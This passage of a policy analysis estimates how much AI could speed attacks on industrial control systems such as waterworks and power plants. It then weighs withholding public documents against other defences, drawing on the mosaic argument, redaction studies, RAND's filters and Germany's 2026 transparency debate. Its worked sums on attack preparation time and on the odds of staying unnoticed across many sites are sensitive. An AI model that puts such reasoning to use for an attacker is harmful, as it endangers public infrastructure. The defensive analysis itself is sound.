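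An attacker might try to send the AI itself across the gap to learn the system on the other side. In the Zero Energy test, the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Leading models run in data centres, and an ordinary plant computer could not process that many tokens with one. A much smaller model might fit, but none has shown comparable ability, and a computer suddenly running at full capacity may attract attention. This obstacle could shrink as small models improve.

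Most modern control systems are less isolated than this. With a one-way gateway, an intruder in the office network may be able to read live data coming out of the plant, and so learn its current state, but cannot send commands back through the gateway.

### How much time AI could save

The time AI saves by speeding up reading depends on how much of the work is reading. As a hypothetical example, suppose preparing an attack on one target takes 2,000 hours of human work, including 1,200 hours finding and studying documents. If AI cuts those 1,200 hours by 95 percent, to 60, the total falls to 860 hours, because access, checking and testing still take 800.

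The attacker can then prepare 2,000 / 860 ≈ 2.3 times as many targets with the same people. Even if reading took no time at all, the gain could never exceed 2,000 / 800 = 2.5. If *d* is the share of the work that goes into documents and *r* is the reduction, the gain is

1 / (1 − *d* × *r*).

Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

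| Share of work on documents | Hours left per target | Gain | Gain if reading took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 860 | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 290 | 6.9 times | 10 times |

Nobody has published how much of an attack's work goes into studying the target. Green and colleagues described the slow matching of equipment to addresses, which suggests that study can take much of the time. But if Langner was right about how much of Stuxnet's cost went into hiding it, and little of the hiding involved reading, then reading documents was less than half the work, and faster reading alone could not have doubled the number of targets attacked with the same effort. A crude effect like the one at the Polish wind farms takes hardly any reading, so faster reading would save little time.

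If most of the 1,200 hours is spent on drawings stolen from the target, AI saves the same number of hours, but the attacker still has to break in to get the drawings.

### Many unlike targets at once

Diversity hinders an attacker most when they want to hit unlike targets at the same time, such as a waterworks, a railway and a power station. In the earlier sum, *T* + *N* × *S*, the attacker makes the type-level effort *T* once because all the sites use similar equipment. If every target is of a different type, the attacker has to repeat that effort for each one, and the total becomes *N* × (*T* + *S*).

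This favours AI, because models are best at general knowledge of products and types of system. A team that knows waterworks would once have had to hire or train a railway specialist, but it can now ask a model, even if no public document reveals anything about the particular railway. This saving is probably real already, but it doesn't require the model to infer anyone's configuration.

Suppose ten people, each working 2,000 hours a year, want to prepare attacks on 20 dissimilar targets. At the 60 percent share, the work takes 40,000 hours, or two years, without AI. If AI reads the documents, it takes 17,200 hours, or a little over ten months. At the 90 percent share, the work with AI would take about three and a half months.

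Shorter preparation also gives the facts about the first target less time to go out of date before the attack. But 16,000 of the 17,200 hours are still for access, checking and testing, so an attacker who automates the reading is left mostly with work that documents can't replace.

An attacker who wants to strike every site at once also has to keep access to the first sites while preparing the last. Suppose the team finishes its reading first and then works through the 20 sites one after another, at 800 hours each. The work inside takes 9.6 months, and the team holds each site for an average of 4.8 months, or 96 site-months in total. If each owner has a 1 percent chance per month of discovering the intrusion, independently of the others, the chance that none of them does is 0.99⁹⁶, or about 38 percent. Reading open documents faster doesn't change this figure, because the team does that reading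 before it enters any site.

Being discovered at one site doesn't necessarily ruin an attacker's plan. But if the owner warns others who use the same equipment or have seen the same intruder, the attacker may lose several sites at once. This risk is somewhat lower when the targets are of different kinds. If a waterworks discovers the intruder, for example, a railway is less likely than another waterworks to look for the same signs.

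### If AI also does the checking

AI saves the attacker much more time if it can also check the configuration from inside. Suppose 500 of the remaining 800 hours are for checking, and AI cuts those by 95 percent as well. The attacker then needs 385 hours in all: 60 for documents, 25 for checking and 300 for everything else. The gain rises from 2.3 to 5.2 times. Its upper limit, if documents and checking took no time at all, rises to 2,000 / 300, or about 6.7 times.

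The team would also spend less time inside the systems. At 325 hours per site, it could work through all 20 sites in 3.9 months and would have access to each for about two months on average. With the same 1 percent monthly risk of discovery per site, the chance that nobody discovers any of the intrusions rises from 38 to about 68 percent.

That assumes AI is no easier to notice than a careful person. If working faster raises the risk of detection to 5 percent a month, the chance of remaining unnoticed at all 20 sites is only about 14 percent, lower than for the slower human team. In this example, AI loses its advantage once the monthly risk passes about 2.4 percent. How easily defenders can notice a model on their network therefore matters about as much as how fast it works, but published tests measure speed far better.

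Quick checking would also make imperfect inference more useful. In the earlier invented example, the list had a one in 50,000 chance of being wholly correct, so a plan based on it would almost certainly fail without checking. If a model can look at the system and correct each wrong entry in minutes, a list with seven right answers out of twelve is a decent start. The attack would then no longer depend on the third premise. But the checking happens inside the target, so inference would not have replaced breaking in.

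An attacker who uses one model to infer the configurations of many sites, and plans to attack them simultaneously, could fail at all of them because the model may misread the same type of drawing each time. Twenty human teams would probably make different mistakes.

The remaining 300 hours include testing, which AI may also shorten by building a simulated copy of the plant. A test on such a copy could reveal a programming error like the one that reversed the relay addresses near Kyiv in 2016, but not a valve that is missing from the documents, because the copy would lack it too. Someone would still have to compare the copy with the real plant to find the missing valve.

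## Whether withholding documents would help

Defenders could try to make the first premise false by publishing less. Public documents about a site like Quillmere normally already omit its network addresses, settings and current state, so withholding more documents would do little to prevent a controlled effect. It could hide product names and parts of the arrangement, which help attackers recognise a site and prepare a break-in. But these facts are scattered across many documents that each look harmless, and somebody has to decide which ones to withhold.

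### The mosaic argument in American law

An executive order that President Obama signed in 2009 let US officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination revealed a relationship that met the usual standard for secrecy and that the separate items did not reveal.

Fredman, who spent 36 years at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, writes in *The ‘Mosaic’ Method and the Value of CIA Names to U.S. Adversaries* (2025) that CIA officers learn the mosaic principle on their first day. Fredman was writing about an unclassified email in which the CIA sent the White House the first names and last initials of everyone it had hired in two years. Officials hoped that using only initials for the last names would protect the new employees. Former officials said an adversary could work out the full names from car registrations, social media and university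 data.

Government lawyers have used the same argument in court to defend refusing requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the Justice Department could withhold the names of people detained after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Officials had argued that a full list could help terrorist groups work out how the investigation was going.

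The legal scholar David Pozen criticised this use of the argument in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). Pozen accepted that adversaries combine harmless facts, but objected that agencies applied the idea in ways nobody could disprove. An official can say that a dull record might reveal something important when combined with others, without showing what it would reveal, and a judge cannot know what else an adversary has. Because an official can say this about almost any record, an agency can also use the argument to hide one that is merely embarrassing. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

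Language models make the official's fear more plausible because they let people combine facts with little effort. They could also make that fear easier to test. An agency could give a model everything already public, once with the disputed record and once without it, and see whether the record helps the model infer the secret.

### Models on both sides of a redaction

In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024) argued that language models help both the officials who release documents and the adversaries who study them. Agencies have far more old records than reviewers can read. President Clinton's library holds 4 terabytes of digital information and President Obama's holds 250. The State Department trained models on its reviewers' past decisions, and by August 2024 the models had gone through more than 450,000 diplomatic cables.

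A foreign intelligence service can use the same kind of model to guess the text behind the black boxes in a released document. The surrounding text provides clues, and the size of a box limits how many characters it can hide. A service that has stolen some originals could compare them with the redacted versions and train a model on the differences. Klein expected most guesses to be wrong but thought a few good ones would justify the effort, because analysts could check them. He had no measurements of how good the guesses would be.

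He points out that a document released today has to stay safe against models that do not exist yet. Models have since improved very quickly at searching for scattered facts, so testing a document against the best model of 2024 would have told a reviewer little about whether it is safe now.

Klein still opposed sharply reducing what agencies release, because he thought the loss of public trust would be intolerable. He suggested that agencies test planned releases against language models. In new documents, they could replace black boxes with short descriptions in brackets, as two Canadian oversight bodies do, so that readers can't tell how long the missing text was. Redacting this way would not help much with a tender, since bidders need to know which product theirs must work with.

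### Deleting one sentence at a time

In *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*, Rollings and Oard (2025) tested whether a reviewer can prevent an inference by deleting part of a document. They begin with a real failure, a 1987 message to Colin Powell that the US government released twice with different parts blacked out. One version mentioned debt talks involving Egypt, and the other included a question about whether American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear. Together with an old newspaper story about a nuclear ship in the Suez Canal, the two versions suggest that the United States was offering debt relief to get nuclear ships through the canal.

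The experiment used 4,000 questions with known answers as stand-ins for secrets. Each question came with ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and answering it normally meant combining facts from two of them. The researchers treated one of those two as a document awaiting release and the other nine paragraphs as already public. They then deleted each sentence of the unreleased paragraph in turn (there were usually about four) and checked whether a system could still answer the question.

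| System | Questions answered | No single deletion prevented the answer | At least one deletion did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Retriever, a specialised question-answering system | 2,722 | 2,083 | 639 |
| GPT-4o | 2,370 | 1,380 | 990 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,935 | 903 | 1,032 |

Beam Retriever, the strongest system, could therefore still infer about three quarters of the secrets it had found, whichever sentence the researchers deleted. In some cases the nine public paragraphs were enough, and in others several sentences gave the same clue.

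Trying every deletion would take too long with a large archive, so the researchers also asked the language models which sentence to remove. Where a protective deletion existed, GPT-4o and Llama each picked one 54 percent of the time, no better than chance. Beam Retriever picked one in 94 percent of its cases. At least in these models, inferring a secret evidently takes a different skill from choosing what to delete to protect it.

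A reviewer also doesn't know which system an adversary will use. Deleting the sentences that stopped GPT-4o stopped Beam Retriever in only 285 of the 639 cases where a single deletion could have worked. In a second experiment, the researchers used a network of linked facts, such as which actor won which award, and treated 150 of the links as secrets. No system could infer 46 of the secrets, and every system could infer another 21 from the public part alone. Another 35 would have needed more than one deletion. Removing a single link helped against at least one system for the remaining 48, fewer than a third of the secrets.

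The language models in this study are more than two years old. Newer ones would probably infer more, but they may also be better at choosing what to delete. The models tested had probably seen the Wikipedia pages in training, so some of their answers may have come from memory, which no deletion could prevent. As in the tests of web search, every question had an answer to find. The researchers deleted single sentences, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of withholding the whole paragraph, and it is better evidence against light editing than against withholding documents altogether.

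### RAND's three filters

American agencies removed many maps and databases from their websites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, often in a hurry and with little guidance. RAND then examined how much of such material could help someone attack an important site. It searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices that published geographic information. From these it chose 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain sensitive information.

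Fewer than 6 percent of the datasets, at most 37, appeared potentially useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1 percent, at most six, were both useful and hard to replace from other sources, and agencies had already withdrawn those. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attacker. They also sampled more than 300 sources outside the federal government and often found the same or better information there.

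RAND found that information for choosing a target was abundant, but the current details of a site's layout, weak points and security needed to plan an attack were scarce in public sources. In the short version of the study, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) expected attackers to get these details from direct observation, textbooks, trade journals and people who knew that type of facility.

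The study proposed that officials ask three questions in order. Would the information help an attacker choose a target or plan an attack? Could the attacker easily get it elsewhere? If it is both useful to an attacker and hard to get elsewhere, does the gain in security from restricting it outweigh the harm to everyone else who uses it? RAND admitted that nobody had a good method for measuring that harm.

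### What AI changes in RAND's test

RAND assessed datasets individually and excluded sensitive information that someone might create by combining sources, although it warned that attackers could do this. That scope was reasonable in 2004, because combining sources took skilled people a long time. A model can now do much of that work cheaply, so an assessment with the same scope would miss the main concern.

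AI makes documents easier to combine, which affects the first two questions in opposite ways. More documents become useful, because a routine award notice may supply the missing link between a site and a product. But fewer documents are hard to replace, because a model that can't find the notice may infer the same fact from other documents. Officials therefore have more reason to withhold documents, but withholding any one of them is less effective.

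As an invented example, suppose five documents each reveal the make of Quillmere's controllers, and a search has an independent 50 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. The owner can withdraw the tender and the job advertisement, but not the supplier's brochure, an engineer's online profile or a visitor's photograph. With those three documents left, the chance is still about 88 percent.

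RAND also assumed that attackers could often visit a site. Someone comparing a hundred waterworks from another continent can't visit them all, so a document that RAND would have considered easy to replace may be by far the easiest source to use. This is a better argument for withholding than the mosaic argument alone, because it applies to attackers who want many targets. AI hardly affects RAND's finding that planning details are scarce, since a model can't read unpublished documents.

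Withdrawing a document also doesn't remove existing copies. If controllers last 20 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, then ten years after owners stop publishing, half of all sites will still have the controllers named in the old documents. Withholding would protect fast-changing facts much sooner, but few of those are public.

### Germany after the Berlin power cut

Germany has debated such restrictions throughout 2026. Early in January, arsonists damaged a cable bridge in Berlin, cutting power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses for days, according to Legal 500's *Neue Resilienzpflichten für die öffentliche Hand* (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz called for an end to public access to information about critical infrastructure. *Open Energy Grid Data*, an open letter against the idea, notes that the EU is having the same debate.

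Two months earlier, the companies that run Germany's long-distance gas pipelines had argued for withholding documents in FNB Gas' *Transparenz und Sicherheit im Gassektor* (2025). They argued that anyone could easily combine an official register of energy installations and their locations with a public platform that shows current electricity generation and demand. This mosaic argument avoids part of Pozen's criticism because it names the sources to be combined. It also concerns current operating status, which hardly any document reveals about Quillmere. Nobody publishes which of Quillmere's pumps are running, whereas German law requires the energy regulator to publish up-to-date information on the availability of power stations.

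That information still doesn't describe the controls inside a power station, and FNB Gas gave no example of an attacker who had used it. The companies proposed limiting access to the responsible authorities, and perhaps to researchers who may not republish the raw data. They also wanted recognised associations, sworn to secrecy, to be consulted on new projects instead of the public. Residents near a planned pipeline would then have no say unless an association represented them.

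On 29 January the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, passed a law on the physical protection of critical infrastructure. Leaders of the governing coalition had just described freely accessible data as a considerable security risk, and with the law the Bundestag passed a resolution asking states and municipalities to review their publication rules (Reuters' *Sicherheit vor Transparenz* (2026)). The first section of the law itself, in the version printed in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), only provides that a national strategy should consider transparency duties.

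The government then turned to the Freedom of Information Act. An attempt to curtail it in June stalled after protests, including some from within the coalition, according to Human Rights Watch's *Germany’s Freedom of Information Under Renewed Attack* (2026). A new draft, which became public on 5 November, would exempt state actions relating to critical infrastructure from the act. Ministries would also have to check whether to delete data they had already published, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Informationsfreiheitsgesetz*. The federal data protection commissioner, Moritz Hennemann, called the aim understandable but the rule too sweeping. He wants authorities to refuse requests only where disclosure could actually endanger infrastructure, a test close to RAND's first question. In November it was still unclear whether the coalition would pursue the draft.

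Human Rights Watch points out that the act already exempts information that could endanger public security. The draft would therefore mainly exempt information that officials cannot show to pose such a danger. Its supporters could reply that harmless records become dangerous when combined, but they would then have to answer Pozen's objection that nobody can test this claim.

AG KRITIS, an independent group of infrastructure specialists, agrees that infrastructure needs better protection and supports several other articles of the draft in principle, but it rejects the change to the act. In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetz zur Anpassung von Transparenz-, Veröffentlichungs- und Informationspflichten* (Atug, 2026), the group's spokesman Johannes Rundfeldt said that a saboteur can find a substation without an information request, but the press and parliament need one to learn whether anyone maintains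 it. Timo Lange of the campaign group Lobbycontrol warned in *Dobrindts Pläne sind „Angriff auf die Pressefreiheit“* that mismanagement and cronyism in public infrastructure would become harder to uncover.

The Berlin bridge appeared on a public map of infrastructure, but people could also see it from the canal path and in satellite pictures (Brown, 2026, *Open grid data has a huge public benefit*), so the map probably made no difference to the arsonists. However, the bridge had little monitoring and its fence had gaps. A report on those gaps could have helped an arsonist, but it could also have helped a journalist get the owner to close them.

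### What people use the data for

Brown, a professor who works on energy models, has an obvious interest in open data, but he lists many other users. The European Commission's research centre used an open model of the grid to study congestion on power lines. World Bank tools that plan rural electrification in 58 countries also rely on open data. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, American emergency managers used infrastructure data that the Department of Homeland Security had published to coordinate their work.

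Most of this data describes pylons and substations that anyone can see. Brown argues that a ban would be useless because countless copies exist and satellites can photograph the lines again. He also thinks the data is too incomplete to model power flows in the detail that would help an adversary. The impossible voltages in Neuendorf's model of the Austrian grid support this view.

But Brown would withhold software versions, security procedures, camera positions and the exact routes of underground cables and pipelines. His case for publishing visible lines therefore doesn't extend to Quillmere's controllers. Energy modellers and plant owners may disagree less about control systems than about maps.

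Even opponents of the German restrictions disagree about buried cables. Manuel Atug, who founded AG KRITIS, told the newspaper taz that secrecy would cause diggers to hit cables more often (taz's *Das neue Kritis-Dachgesetz*). Builders could ask the authorities about each street before digging, but Atug expects this to cause long delays.

Public purchasing has a similar compromise. Quillmere's owner could publish a short notice and show the technical details only to bidders who sign a confidentiality agreement. Some small firms might not bother to apply, and with fewer bids the owner could pay more. Outsiders would also find it harder to notice requirements written to suit a favoured supplier. The details would still end up on the servers of every company that considered bidding, including those that lost, and thieves could find them there.

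### Protection that doesn't depend on secrecy

Kerckhoffs's principle is an old security maxim that designers should assume their opponents know the system in detail. Changing default logins follows it most closely. Varying configurations and limiting contractors' files still keep information from attackers, but the public has little use for that information.

| Measure | What an outsider loses | Effect if old documents are already public | Main cost |
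|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding public documents | Some product names, parts of the arrangement | Little until the system changes | Fewer bids, less research and scrutiny |
| Changing default logins | The use of passwords printed in manuals | Full | Staff time, keeping track of passwords |
| Varying names, addresses and settings | The ability to apply one site's pattern to another | Full for whatever the owner changes | Confusion during repairs, more training |
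| Limiting contractors' files | Details of many sites from one theft | None for files already stolen | Slower support, more work for the owner |

Changing default logins has the best evidence behind it. In Poland, attackers did most of their damage through passwords that anyone could find in a manual, and computers with a different password survived. The manual can then stay online because it no longer contains a working password. But each site needs its own password, and an owner without a complete inventory will miss some devices.

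Varying configurations between sites would raise *S*, the cost of studying one site. If a contractor assigned controller addresses at random, one leaked project file would no longer reveal the pattern for the contractor's other sites, although an intruder already on the network could still find the addresses by scanning. Buying a different make of controller for every site would be more expensive, because it means more spare parts and more products to keep updated. Choosing an alarm limit at random to confuse attackers is dangerous if another limit is safer.

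Limiting what contractors keep could do more than withholding tenders, because their files may contain the addresses and limits that public documents lack. Suppose breaking into a contractor takes 1,000 hours. That works out to 20 hours per site if the contractor has files on 50 sites, but 200 if it has deleted old projects and kept only five. The owner needs a complete copy before anything is deleted, because the contractor may have the only accurate drawing of the plant.

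Germany's new law instead collects some information in one place. The committee's version requires operators to tell the federal cybersecurity office which types of critical components they use. The law covers about 2,000 operators, according to Legal 500. The office will not publish the list and presumably protects it better than an engineering firm would, but a single theft could reveal the component types used by every operator.
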